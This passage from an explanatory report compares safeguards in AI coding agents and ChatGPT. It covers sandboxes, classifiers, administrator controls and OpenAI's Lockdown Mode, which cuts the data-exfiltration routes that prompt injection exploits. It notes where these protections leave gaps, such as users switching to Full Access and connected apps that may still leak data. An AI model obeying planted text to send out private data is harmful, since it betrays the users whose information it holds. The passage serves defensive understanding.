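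The two coding agents also start with different safeguards. Codex begins in a sandbox where it can edit the project and run local commands, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that network access is off unless the user enables it. Claude Code relies first on its classifier, and users can add a sandbox. Codex's default better limits the damage from an attack that no model detects. However, OpenAI warns that constant requests to leave the sandbox frustrate users, some of whom then switch to "Full Access" and lose both the sandbox and the approval requests.

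In all these products, a malicious user can choose the most permissive setting. Company administrators can partly prevent this, for example by turning off auto mode in Claude Code or deciding which apps ChatGPT may use. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes similar controls over spending and actions that change data, for agents that employees share.

### Restricted modes for high-risk users

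Some users have more to lose from prompt injection than others. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. It launched for workplaces in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting is for potential victims, whereas OpenAI makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers likely to misuse its models.

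Lockdown Mode mainly removes ways for data to leave, the third part of Willison's lethal trifecta. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it can't send private information to an attacker's website by loading an address. The mode also turns off the autonomous agent and deep research features, and stops ChatGPT from displaying images from the web or running code that uses the network. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when planted text has misled the model.

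Planted text can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* also warns that connected apps may still leak data. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live connections and changes to outside services when they conflict with its protections. In larger workplaces, administrators choose which apps remain available, and OpenAI advises them to allow changes only where an attacker couldn't see the result. By that standard, they shouldn't allow changes to a shared document that outsiders can read, even if the app is trustworthy.

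Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT much less useful, and OpenAI says most people don't need it. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, so programmers have to restrict that separately. Users with personal accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat. They are most likely to do so when they need a live website or a connected account, which is when they are most exposed to the attacks the mode is meant to stop.
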